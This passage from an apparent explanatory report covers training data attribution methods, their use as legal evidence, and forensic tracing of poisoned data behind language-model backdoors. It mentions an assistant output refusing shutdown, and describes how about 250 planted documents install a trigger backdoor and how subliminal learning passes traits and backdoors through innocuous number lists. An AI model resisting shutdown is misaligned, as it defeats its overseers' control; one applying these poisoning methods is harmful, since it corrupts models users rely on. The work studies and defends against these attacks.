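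EK-FAC ignores interactions between the model's layers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 16 trillion entries. EK-FAC replaces them with a table of 1 million entries describing how the inputs vary together and a similar table of 16 million entries for the gradients at the outputs. Together, the tables approximate the directions in which the loss curves. The "eigenvalue correction" then measures the curvature along each of those directions directly. Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to the layers that hold most of the weights and treated the rest of the model as fixed.

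Because training had not reached a minimum of the loss, they also used a version of the Hessian that has no negative eigenvalues and added a small constant to it. The score instead estimates what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model to fit z slightly better while keeping its other outputs and its weights close to where they were. EK-FAC matched this target about as well as an older method that took far longer. Grosse and colleagues did not compare the scores with the results of retraining, which would have taken too much computation. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing data from language models' training sets.

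Scoring every passage in the pretraining set would also have taken as much compute as pretraining, and the researchers would have had to repeat it for each output they wanted to explain. One solution was to filter the data first with TF-IDF, an ordinary search technique that ranks passages higher if they share unusual words with the output, and score only the top 10,000. This biases the result, since a passage that influenced the model without sharing the output's vocabulary never gets a score.

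Their other solution was to search unfiltered passages and compare each one with dozens of outputs together, so that they calculated its gradient only once. They scanned at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), or around five billion tokens in total. This was a fraction of the training set, and they acknowledge that they probably missed passages with higher scores than any they found.

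### What the top passages looked like

In one of the outputs, an AI assistant refused to be shut down after a user told it that an experiment was over and asked for its consent. For the smallest model, with 810 million parameters, the top passages had little in common with the refusal beyond shared phrases. One came from an article on Israeli politics, about a government that had no right "to continue existing".

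For the largest model, the most influential passage was a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*, in which a spaceship's crew prepare to leave its computer, Hal, behind. Another passage described a man dying of thirst in a desert while a snake watched him. Grosse and colleagues saw the common theme as a wish to go on living.

The researchers found the same pattern in other tests. For a maths problem about a girl selling hair clips, one of the most influential passages for the small model came from a lawsuit over the clips that hold up a lift. For the large model, one was a worked explanation of how to average numbers of friends. When they translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish, the English passages most influential for the original had almost no influence in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

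This is encouraging for a novelist who says that a model has absorbed her themes without copying her sentences, because a search for matching text would miss such an influence. But a high score doesn't show which feature of a passage mattered. Hal's scene includes the line "I enjoy working with human beings", and the assistant had said "I enjoy living and learning", so the wording may have contributed as well as the theme. *Under the Influence* (2026) makes this criticism of evaluations on pretraining data in general, because a passage may score highly for a feature that merely tends to accompany the one the researcher cares about.

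Grosse and colleagues also left out passages whose influence came from only a few tokens. These passages often looked irrelevant, but the researchers could not tell whether the scores were errors. Leaving them out is reasonable in exploratory research, but an expert witness would have to defend it, much as Moore had to defend ignoring small payments in *D'Aloia*. The scores were also for pretrained models smaller than the one behind the assistant, so they help explain how such an answer became possible, but not why the fine-tuned assistant gave it.

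### How thinly influence was spread

In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the output. But 1% of a ten-million-passage scan is still 100,000 passages. The percentages also leave out negative influence. Measured this way, the mean of 5 in the earlier example would be attributed entirely to the 10.

Single passages had little effect on these outputs. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the passage to the training data would multiply the probability of the whole output by about 2.7. No passage scored that high for any of the eight outputs that Grosse and colleagues plotted for the largest model, and few scored above 0.1, which corresponds to an increase of about 11%. They concluded that the model had learned these answers from many examples together. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to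 the training data* (2023), a summary for general readers, adds that the model did not appear to be reciting individual examples.

Famous quotations were the exception. For all six that the researchers tested, the highest-scoring passages contained the quotation itself. The top score was 0.452 for the Gettysburg Address but only 0.009 for the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*, although the top 100 passages for that sentence all contained it almost word for word. One more copy of such a well-known line makes almost no difference. The same would be true of a much-quoted passage from the novelist's work, even if the model could recite it perfectly.

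### Datamodels and TRAK

Researchers with enough computing power can avoid the Hessian altogether by training many models on random subsets of the data, recording how each one behaves, and fitting a simple equation to the results. In *Datamodels* (2022), the equation gives each training example a number and predicts a model's behaviour by adding a constant to the numbers of all the examples in its training set. On a standard collection of small images, these sums predicted the average behaviour of newly trained models almost perfectly. The approach is impractical for large models because it requires training so many of them.

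*TRAK* (2023) introduced a method of the same name that needs less computation. It treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights, compresses each example's gradient into a short list of numbers, and applies a formula much like the influence function. The method worked on image classifiers and the language models BERT and mT5, but its accuracy depends on how well the linear approximation fits.

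Researchers often compare such methods by the linear datamodeling score. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) retrained a model several times on each of 100 random subsets of the training data and averaged the behaviour for each subset. They also added up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset. The score is the rank correlation between these averages and sums, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

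A method could do very well on this test and still miss planted documents. If ten planted documents are each enough to cause the misbehaviour, only a subset that leaves out all ten will show any change. When each subset contains a random half of the data, about one subset in a thousand leaves out all ten. With 100 subsets, the chance that at least one does so is about one in ten.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train the finished model a little further on one of its own outputs, and separately train it to make that output less likely. They then check which training passages have become easier or harder for the model to predict. They say this works for style as well as facts, which would suit the novelist. They still call finding the most influential data for an output "a fundamental open problem".

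### Order and forgetting

An influence function uses only the finished weights, so it can't take account of whether training reached a document on the first day or the last. This order matters in Anna and Ben's toy model, where each training step keeps 80% of the current w and adds a fifth of the new number. Anna's 2 takes w from 0 to 0.4. Ben's step then reduces that 0.4 to 0.32 and adds 0.8 from his 4, which brings w to 1.12. After ten more steps on other people's numbers, about 0.03 of Anna's contribution would remain.

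The 80% is one minus the step size times the curvature, or 1 − 0.1 × 2. In a large model, the curvature differs with the direction in which the weights move. Where it is high, later training soon wipes out the effect of an early example. In a direction a hundred times flatter, each step would keep 99.8% of the effect, and 98% would remain after ten steps. Calculating step by step how much of the effect remains is called unrolling. It requires a record of the weights at every step, and by 2024 the largest model on which anyone had done it exactly had 300,000 parameters.

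Bae and colleagues' method, SOURCE, approximates unrolling from a few saved copies of the model. It divides training into segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each one. This helps most when training has several stages. When the researchers trained image classifiers on one set of pictures and then on another, SOURCE predicted the first set's effect on the final model better than influence functions, which treat the two sets as one. A developer who pretrains a language model on planted documents and then fine-tunes it on something else faces the same problem on a much larger scale.

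*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the influence function exactly by working backwards through the whole training run, with the starting weights and the order of the data fixed. Most other methods estimate how models trained on different data would behave on average, but MAGIC estimates how this particular model would have turned out, which is closer to what a contributor wants to know in a dispute over one developer's model. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the fine-tuning data from a two-billion-parameter language model, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing.

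MAGIC's accuracy declines as the share of data removed rises towards 20%, because its estimate is still linear. It also needs a training process that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and standard processes often don't. Examining each output costs three to five times as much as training the model. If training cost £100 million, explaining a single sentence would cost £300 million or more, and retraining once without the novelist's books would be cheaper. MAGIC is worthwhile when an investigator has one misbehaviour to explain and a very large number of possible sources.

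In the toy model, each step removes a fifth of what is left of everyone's contribution, exactly as a rolling charge does when a fifth of the balance is withdrawn, and then adds a new contribution. This forgetting is a little like first in, first out, since early contributions tend to disappear sooner, but under that rule Anna would lose everything before Ben lost anything. Unrolling turns the log of step sizes into a ledger here, and its entries, 0.32 for Anna and 0.8 for Ben, add up.

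This breaks down in a real network because the curvature depends on the weights, which depend on all the earlier data. Removing Anna would change how quickly everybody else's contributions shrink. There is also no good equivalent of the lowest intermediate balance. In *Roscoe v Winder*, Wigham's later deposits could not restore the company's claim to money he had already spent. In a network, the loss sometimes curves downwards, and each step then multiplies an early contribution by more than one. Something a model learned from planted documents could be almost undetectable in a copy saved halfway through training and strong at the end. (SOURCE would miss this growth, because its approximation to the Hessian excludes negative curvature.)

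### When either of two documents is enough

Leave-one-out effects are misleading when either of two identical documents is enough to make a model misbehave. Each document scores zero, although removing both would end the misbehaviour.

The Shapley value avoids this by giving the credit to whichever document joins the training set first, and then averaging over the possible orders.

| | Added by document A | Added by document B |
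|---|---|---|
| A joins first | 1 | 0 |
| B joins first | 0 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | ½ | ½ |
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0 |

With m copies, each gets 1/m, as *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves for a more general case. *Data Shapley* (2019), which brought the idea to machine learning, shows that it is the only way of valuing data that meets a short list of fairness conditions, including that data which never makes a difference gets nothing. An exact calculation requires a model for every combination of contributors, and a hundred contributors have more than a million trillion trillion combinations. Researchers therefore sample a limited number of orders for adding contributors.

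The stolen premiums in *Foskett* also had a leave-one-out effect of zero, because Murphy's earlier premiums would have kept the policy going until he died. The majority still gave the buyers 40%, based on what each side had paid. The Shapley value of the buyers' money is zero too, because the premiums were not interchangeable in the way that identical documents are. Without the earlier premiums there would have been no policy for the stolen money to maintain, so the buyers' money adds nothing in either order. Its Shapley value would be higher if the calculation included the protection that the stolen premiums provided while nobody knew when Murphy would die, but there is no reason it would then equal 40%.

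An equal split between copies can also be unfair. If the developer collected the novelist's own file and copies of her book from 99 pirate sites, her file gets a hundredth of the credit. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) objects that somebody who only duplicates data gains at its creator's expense, and proposes taking into account which data came from which. That requires evidence of who copied whom. Treating all the copies as one contribution is simpler, but the novelist and the pirates might disagree about whose it is. Planted documents are harder to group than copies if their author has worded each one differently.

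Practical attribution methods also become less accurate when many documents state the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. With one document per fact, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time and EK-FAC 70%. With fifty differently worded documents per fact, fewer than 10% of TRAK's top fifty documents were right, compared with 45% of EK-FAC's.

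Part of the reason is that the usual loss has a gradient proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Once p reaches 0.99, the words that taught the model that token have almost no gradient left to measure. This may also explain the tiny score for *Anna Karenina*. Another cause is that the methods average over whole documents when only a few tokens matter. Correcting both problems raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

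*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could exploit such differences between methods by choosing the one that supports their claim and ignoring the others' negative results. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, a keyword search found the right documents more reliably than the uncorrected methods because the invented names were distinctive. A keyword search would probably also find a planted trigger phrase, but it would return every document containing the phrase, including any that had no effect on the model.

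## Checking influence scores by retraining: the Copenhagen experiments

The most direct way to check influence scores is to retrain a model without some of its data and see what changes. Researchers at the IT University of Copenhagen did this in *Under the Influence* (November 2026), with models small enough to train many times. They chose a property that only some sentences in a corpus have, then trained one model on the whole corpus and another on the corpus without those sentences. If only the first model learned the property, it presumably did so from the removed sentences, and a good attribution method should give those sentences the highest scores.

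### Removing a rule of grammar

Four of the properties were rules of English grammar. The researchers tested each model on pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect. A model passed a pair if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability, so a model that guessed would pass about half of them. They used 100 pairs for the rule about words like "anymore", which need a negative, and 1,000 for each of the others. The column headings below give the size of the corpus in tokens. In each cell, the first figure is the pass rate after training on everything, and the second is the rate after training without the relevant sentences.

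| Correct / incorrect | 68 million | 130 million | 1.3 billion | 5.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy hurt himself / herself | 58.1%, 61.7% | 59.6%, 56.9% | 74.7%, 30.5% | 75.0%, 49.9% |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 34.0%, 18.0% | 41.0%, 26.0% | 73.0%, 46.0% | 86.0%, 54.0% |
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 91.7%, 68.5% | 97.1%, 87.5% | 98.1%, 93.4% | 98.1%, 91.3% |
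| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 21.8%, 12.6% | 22.0%, 19.5% | 39.3%, 27.8% | 58.7%, 44.5% |

With the largest corpus, removing sentences that contain words like "himself" lowered the first pass rate to the level of guessing, but the third pass rate hardly fell. The rule it measures seems easy to learn, and the filter also missed some of the sentences that teach that rule, catching 78% of them in a sample that the researchers checked by hand.

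The effect of removing data also depends on model size. Removing the "himself" sentences slightly raised the smallest model's score but lowered the third model's by 44 points and the largest model's by 25.

These totals combine changes in both directions. For "himself" and the largest corpus, the full model passed 354 pairs that the filtered model failed, but the filtered model passed 103 that the full model failed. The researchers could not explain the 103. A model is unlikely to learn to use "himself" by never reading it, so something else probably changed those answers, perhaps the order of the data, which differed between the two models. If the same thing changed a similar number of answers the other way, the missing sentences did not cause around 100 of the 354 differences.

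### The ten highest scores

The researchers next took the pairs that only the full model had passed and scored a sample of five million training sentences for each pair. A sentence's score was its influence on the correct version minus its influence on the incorrect one. They compared three ways of estimating influence. GradSim measures how similar two gradients are and ignores curvature. TrackStar estimates curvature from the gradients of the training and test sentences. K-FAC is Grosse and colleagues' method without its eigenvalue correction. The table gives the share of the ten top-scoring sentences that came from the removed part of the largest corpus.

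| Correct sentence | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy hurt himself | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| I'm not playing anymore | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| There are few cars | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Which girls ran? | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

K-FAC did best on all four rules. But BM25, a keyword search that doesn't use the model, scored 100% on "himself" and about equalled K-FAC on "Which girls ran?". It did worse on the other two. The researchers had picked out the "himself" sentences by searching for those same words, so BM25's perfect score there is less impressive.

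Many of K-FAC's apparent mistakes were reasonable. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but a model learns from it that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. The hit rate therefore understates how often the methods found something relevant. For the same reason, a behaviour may depend partly on contributors whose text never displays it.

False attributions are a bigger worry. For "himself" and "Which girls ran?", the hit rate was only a little lower on pairs that the model had not learned from the removed sentences. High scores in these two cases seem to reflect how closely a training sentence resembles the test sentence, whether or not the model's answer depended on that training sentence. For the same reason, a novelist's books could score highly on a passage that the model would have written without them.

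For "himself" and "anymore", K-FAC did much worse when the researchers scored the correct sentence alone instead of comparing it with an incorrect one. Unlike a grammatical sentence, a paragraph that sounds like a particular novelist has no obvious wrong version. Her expert would have to choose one, and the choice could change the ranking.

### Facts that survived the removal

The researchers repeated the experiment with facts, such as which city is a country's capital. They counted a model as correct on a fact if it ranked the right answer first for all three wordings of the question. They removed every sentence that named both the city and the country, and every sentence that named only one of them unless that name was very common.

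A model trained on Wikipedia got 659 of the 3,221 facts that its corpus supported well enough to test right. The filtered model got 398 of those right, plus another 158 that the full model got wrong. Some of the gains came from removing a competing answer. For example, a model may be more likely to choose "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic if "Warsaw" is not in its training data.

On this evidence, an encyclopaedia publisher could prove that its articles stated a fact and that the model reproduced it, but still fail to prove that the articles were the cause. The model may have inferred the fact from the names that remained or from related facts.

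The influence methods also did worse on facts. At best, 26% of the top ten sentences for the Wikipedia model named both things in the fact, and 35% did for a model trained on the other corpus. Both figures are far better than chance, but most of K-FAC's top ten sentences for the Wikipedia model named only one of the two. About a fifth had no verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers blame a step that puts all gradients on the same scale, which gives a name more weight in a very short sentence.

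Keyword search is less useful for style. Berdoz and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia abstracts and on old literary texts. They then trained each model for one more step on the passages a method ranked highest, and measured how much the probability of a chosen output changed. On Wikipedia, the top passage from BM25, a keyword search method, changed it by 159%, and the top passage from their own method changed it by 134%. On the literary texts, BM25's top twenty passages changed it by 104%, their method's by 471% and random passages by 43%. They also retrained the literary model without the top passages for four outputs, and removing their method's choices did the most damage. This retraining result is weak evidence, though, because it covers only four outputs from a model trained on two million tokens.

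### Two runs on the same data

The Copenhagen researchers trained each version of each model only once, so they could not measure how much of any difference between versions was due to chance. The starting weights and the order of the data are usually random, so even an exact retraining test gives a noisy result.

Suppose chance moves a measure of the model's style by a standard deviation of s = 1 point from run to run, and the novelist's books raise it by half a point on average. With n runs on each side, the standard error of the difference is

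s × √(2/n)

With one run with the books and one without, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, and the measured effect will have the wrong sign 36% of the time. To make the standard error half the size of the effect, the tester needs 32 runs with the books and 32 without.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose predicting how the data changes the distribution of outcomes over many training runs. They show that influence functions follow from this approach as a limiting case of unrolling, without Koh and Liang's assumption that the loss has a single lowest point. This may help explain why influence functions work on neural networks. They tested the approach by choosing which data to drop when training image classifiers and by finding influential examples for image generators.

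An earlier version of *Distributional Training Data Attribution* reports that some training examples drastically change the spread of results across training runs without necessarily changing the average. For example, a model might score 5 out of 10 for politeness in every run without a particular document. When the document is included, half the runs might score 0 and the other half 10. The average is still 5, so a tester who looked only at averages would conclude that the document had no effect.

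The spread can also help to settle causation for a single model. Suppose a developer trains 100 models with some planted documents and 30 misbehave. It then repeats the runs without the documents, keeping the starting weights and the order of the remaining data the same, and 10 misbehave. At most 10 of the original 30 would have misbehaved anyway, so the documents made the difference in at least 20. If the disputed model is typical of the 30, the documents probably caused its misbehaviour, which is enough for an ordinary civil claim. If 20 models had misbehaved without the documents, the experiment would show only that the documents made the difference in at least a third of the 30.

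### Errors in following the training path

Methods that follow the training path, such as unrolling, instead estimate effects within the one run that produced the disputed model. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, checked two such methods by leaving an example out of a single training step and rerunning the rest of training.

The researchers found that existing methods use the wrong formula for most modern models. The formula assumes the simple rule in Anna and Ben's example, where each step is a fixed multiple of the current gradient. Most developers instead use AdamW, which also uses earlier gradients and adjusts the step size separately for each weight. The table shows how closely the scores' ranking of examples matched the ranking from retraining, where 1 is a perfect match. Each cell covers the range of step sizes the researchers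 tried.

| Model | Simple formula | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, further trained on Wikipedia text | 0.37 to 0.48 | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), fine-tuned on instructions | 0.16 to 0.33 | 0.28 to 0.67 |

Most of the remaining error comes from assuming that an example's effect is linear at every training step. This error grows with the size of the steps and the number remaining, so it is largest for documents used early in a long run. The scores are therefore less reliable for a novelist whose books were used in pretraining. Rounding and small differences in the order of calculations on graphics chips add a little more error, and they also affect real retraining.

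Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that uses the original run to estimate the error for each example. Its estimates had correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual size of the error in the weights. A witness could use the formula to say which scores deserve the least confidence, but only with a full record of the run.

### Twelve methods and one set of documents

Comparing methods with each other takes far less computation than retraining, but it can show only that they can't all be right, while retraining can show that a method is wrong. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, two researchers at the University of Vienna fine-tuned seven language models on five datasets each. For each model and dataset, they scored 1,000 documents with twelve methods of four kinds: those based on gradients, on the model's internal states, on separate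 software that compares meanings, and on shared words.

Methods of different kinds ranked the documents very differently. The researchers also checked how well one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Between methods of different kinds, the predictions were right more than 65% of the time only when one method used shared words and the other compared meanings. The pattern was much the same for all seven models, so testing another model would probably not have removed the disagreement.

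Some disagreement between the rankings is expected, because a search for shared words measures only resemblance. But influence functions and plain gradient similarity, which both use the model's gradients, also ranked the full set very differently. An expert who reports only one ranking leaves out information that the other side would want.

### Deleting examples and rewriting them

If high-scoring examples cause a behaviour, deleting them should weaken it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* tested this by fine-tuning four models of one to seven billion parameters. The behaviour was declining to answer questions with no known answer. The researchers ranked the fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC, took 2.5% of them from the top or bottom of the ranking, and retrained with those examples deleted or counted twice. They kept the data in the same order each time.

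Deleting or doubling high-scoring examples had no reliable effect on the behaviour, and overall worked no better than doing the same to random examples. In some runs, the behaviour moved in the opposite direction from the one the scores predicted.

The researchers then kept the questions in the selected examples and replaced the answers. Using replacements that declined to answer made the model decline more often, and using attempted answers made it decline less often. Both effects were much larger than those from rewriting random examples. The scores had therefore identified examples where a change would affect the model's behaviour, even though removing the original text made little difference.

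They saw the same contrast when they tested whether a seven-billion-parameter model refused harmful requests. On HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, the unmodified model scored 0.841 (higher is safer).

| Examples changed | Deleted | Answers rewritten to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Those scored as most helpful to refusal | 0.825 | 0.416 |
| Those scored as most harmful to refusal | 0.825 | 0.584 |
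| Random | 0.806 | 0.631 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly taught the model to refuse had the same effect as deleting those that supposedly taught it not to refuse. Deleting random examples did slightly more damage than deleting either set.

A contributor who wants to prove that their data caused a model's behaviour needs the deletion result. One likely reason deletion had weak effects is that the other 97.5% of the examples taught the same behaviour. The rewriting result matters more to a developer worried about sabotage, because someone who can alter a few well-chosen examples could do harm far out of proportion to their number.

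### What a court would ask

An American federal judge would assess attribution evidence under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert witnesses. The party offering the evidence must show that it rests on sufficient facts or data and on reliable principles and methods, and that the expert
applied them reliably to the case (summarised in Stone, *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI-Generated Courtroom Evidence*). In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider, among other things, whether the method is testable, its known or potential error rate, and whether standards control its use.

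Attribution can be tested, since a tester can compare any score with the result of retraining. Its error rate is harder to state, because K-FAC's hit rate in Copenhagen ranged from 30% to 86% depending on the rule of grammar, so an expert can't quote a single figure. The researchers also calculated those rates only for answers that retraining had already linked to the removed sentences, and in a lawsuit that link would be in dispute. The court would want to know how often the method points to a contributor whose data made no difference, and the results for "himself" suggest that this could happen often. *Under the Influence* warns that such mistakes could lead to "unfair compensation" and "unwarranted blame".

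An expert could partly solve this by measuring the method's error rate on a model close to the disputed one. For instance, she could fine-tune copies of it with and without sets of documents similar to the claimant's, and count how often the method attributed the behaviour to a set that had made no difference. This would take far less computation than repeating the pretraining, but the error rate might be different for documents used in pretraining.

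Moore's evidence in *D'Aloia* would have been hard to admit under Rule 702, mainly because he had no stable method. Farnhill heard the evidence and then found that he could not rely on it, but an American judge could have kept it from the jury. An attribution expert has more choices to make than Moore did, including the measure of behaviour, the sentence to compare it with, and which outputs to test. The safest course is to write them all down before calculating any scores, and to report the results of every method tried. Otherwise the other side can fairly suggest that the expert picked the method that favoured the client, as the Vienna researchers feared somebody might.

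Rule 702 applies to witnesses. A proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standard to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, according to the draft reproduced by Bexis (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that the advisory committee on evidence decided in May not to advance the proposal, and that any version is more than three years from taking effect. In June its parent committee sent the proposal back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The American Bar Association had opposed the rule as redundant, and LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) adds that the advisory committee planned a small conference on it for the autumn.

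The delay makes little difference to a contributor who calls an expert. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) presents the law professor Jeffrey Bellin's argument that existing rules require experts to show that their AI tools are reliable. He sees a gap for other witnesses who report what an AI system told them, such as a police officer who says that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Similarly, a novelist could try to testify that an online attribution tool had named her books, or that the model had admitted learning from them. The court would not learn from either statement how the tool or the model had reached its answer.

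### Who could retrain the model

A retraining test requires the training data, the code and settings, and enough computing power. The Copenhagen researchers had all three because they built their own models from freely licensed text. They estimate that repeating all their reported experiments would take about 730 hours on one graphics chip, which a university can easily provide.

Training computation grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens. A model with 70 billion weights trained on ten trillion tokens would need about 350,000 times as much computation as the largest Copenhagen model. If one run costs £100 million, the 64 runs in the earlier example would cost £6.4 billion, which is far too much to spend on settling the claim of one novelist whose share by word count came to £1,200.

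Retraining a smaller model in place of the original takes less compute but may give a different result. A tester who used only the 68-million-token model would have concluded that the "himself" sentences had no benefit, and one who used the 1.3-billion-token model would have overstated their importance to the largest model. Fine-tuning is more practical to test, because the tester can start from the existing pretrained model and repeat only the last stage. That would suit a dispute about documents planted in the fine-tuning data, but it can't show how the novelist's books affected the model during pretraining.

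Outsiders can run such tests on the few models whose developers publish enough of their data and code. The Vienna researchers, for example, fine-tuned models on the dataset that OLMo 2's developers had released. For most commercial models, only the developer has the data and the code, so a contributor would need a court to order the developer to run the test or to let an independent expert run it on the developer's computers. The court should also fix the measure of behaviour and the number of runs in advance. Otherwise, the developer could train several pairs of models and disclose only the pair in which the contributor's data made no difference.

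## Poisoned documents: finding the source of a backdoor

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, and it takes very few documents to create one. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published the largest experiments on this up to then. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more text, as is usual, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

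The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through each training set. Each planted document began like an ordinary one, then gave the trigger phrase followed by several hundred tokens of gibberish. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The backdoor didn't work with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the amount of ordinary text made no real difference.

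Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the backdoor caused £10 million of damage and a court divided liability in proportion to the volume of text, the person who planted them would owe £16 and the innocent contributors would owe the rest.

The number of poisoned documents is more informative than their share of the training set, but it also complicates attribution. Suppose a backdoor needs 200 documents, and two people independently plant 125 each with the same trigger. Neither batch is enough alone, so removing either one ends the misbehaviour, and a retraining test attributes all of it to each person.

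Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of planted examples mattered far more than whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 ordinary ones. But they tested only simple backdoors and did not check whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive later safety training. In one experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text.

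### Narrowing down the suspects

An investigator who starts from the misbehaviour has to find a group of documents without knowing which ones belong to it. Splitting the training set in half at random and testing the effect of removing each half doesn't work. If someone planted 250 documents and the backdoor needs 200, removing either half leaves only about 125, so the backdoor disappears each time and the test can't show which half matters. If someone planted 1,000, about 500 remain whichever half is removed, and the backdoor persists. The investigator has to sort the data first, so that the planted documents end up together.

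In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) developed a way to find the training examples responsible for a backdoor in image classifiers and malware detectors. For each training example, they calculated how the weights in the model's last layer would change if the model had to forget it. They then sorted the examples into two groups according to how similar these changes were. To test a group, they fine-tuned the model to forget that group while keeping the rest, which takes much less computation than retraining, and tried the misclassified input again. If the model was still at least as confident in the wrong answer, they ruled the group out and split the remaining examples again. In the backdoor tests they analysed most closely, the search took no more than four rounds.

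Across all the attacks, at least 98.4% of the examples they identified were planted, and they found at least 96.8% of the planted ones. The few they missed in one attack on face recognition had hardly contributed to the backdoor. Influence functions scored below 69% on both measures in a test on small images. The calculation had not finished after 15 days on a much larger image collection.

These results are less encouraging for a language model than they look, because a tenth of the training data in the standard backdoor tests was poisoned. That much is far easier to find than 250 poisoned documents in a pretraining set.

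### Tracing backdoors in language models

The 2022 method, Poison Forensics, did badly on a model that completes computer code. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model on 80,000 ordinary files and usually 20 planted ones that taught it to suggest insecure code. Depending on the attack, the method missed between 17% and 89% of the planted files.

The researchers' method, CodeTracer, missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. It gives the insecure suggestion to a separate language model, which describes the flaw. A search then finds the 500 training files with the most similar code, and the language model checks whether each one has the same flaw. This costs about 33 cents per suggestion. After the researchers removed the files CodeTracer identified, the attack succeeded on at most 3% of prompts.

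CodeTracer's reported false positive rate of 0.00 is rounded. In one test, it wrongly identified 40 of the 80,000 ordinary files. Since there were only 20 planted files, about two thirds of the files it identified were ordinary. If one person planted the 20 and each of the other 40 had a different author, 40 of the 41 suspects did nothing wrong. Some may have written the same insecure line by mistake, and CodeTracer would still identify their files because it selects files that resemble the bad suggestion without testing each file's effect.

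Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned three language models of seven or eight billion parameters on data containing a backdoor, then used the models' own calculations to look for the planted examples. Only 3% to 5% of the 100 examples that influence functions ranked highest were planted. The figure rose to nearly 100% when the researchers compared examples by the model's internal state just before it answers, together with the change in that state that would make the answer more likely. This test is easier than a real investigation because the planted examples share a trigger, which probably gives them similar internal states.

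Influence scores are more useful for harmful examples that don't depend on a trigger. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used them to identify fine-tuning data that made models misbehave more, or less, across unrelated subjects. *Concept Influence* (2026), which checks its rankings by retraining, also found that some examples of the same kind did more harm than others. But the most influential examples in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* differed from model to model, so an investigator who used a substitute for the disputed model could accuse the wrong supplier.

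Suspicious behaviour may also arise without anyone having planted it. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes such a case, in which models wrongly rejected true statements because their training data contained many examples of rejecting false ones. Removing those examples reduced the problem, and so did adding examples of accepting true statements.

All of this requires the training data. *ToxScreen* (2026) considers cases where the attacker has deleted the planted data, or the developer has released the model without its training set. An investigator may still recover the trigger from the model, but has no documents to trace it to.

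### Data with no sign of the behaviour

CodeTracer would be of little use against planted data that looks nothing like the misbehaviour. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a trait to another through such data, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain the usual experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard answers that contain anything other than correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists without mentioning cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it may now choose cats.

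A backdoor can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French when the prompt contained a woman's name. The teacher's number lists contained no names or French, but a student trained on them answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's. Searching those lists for the trigger or the behaviour would have found nothing.

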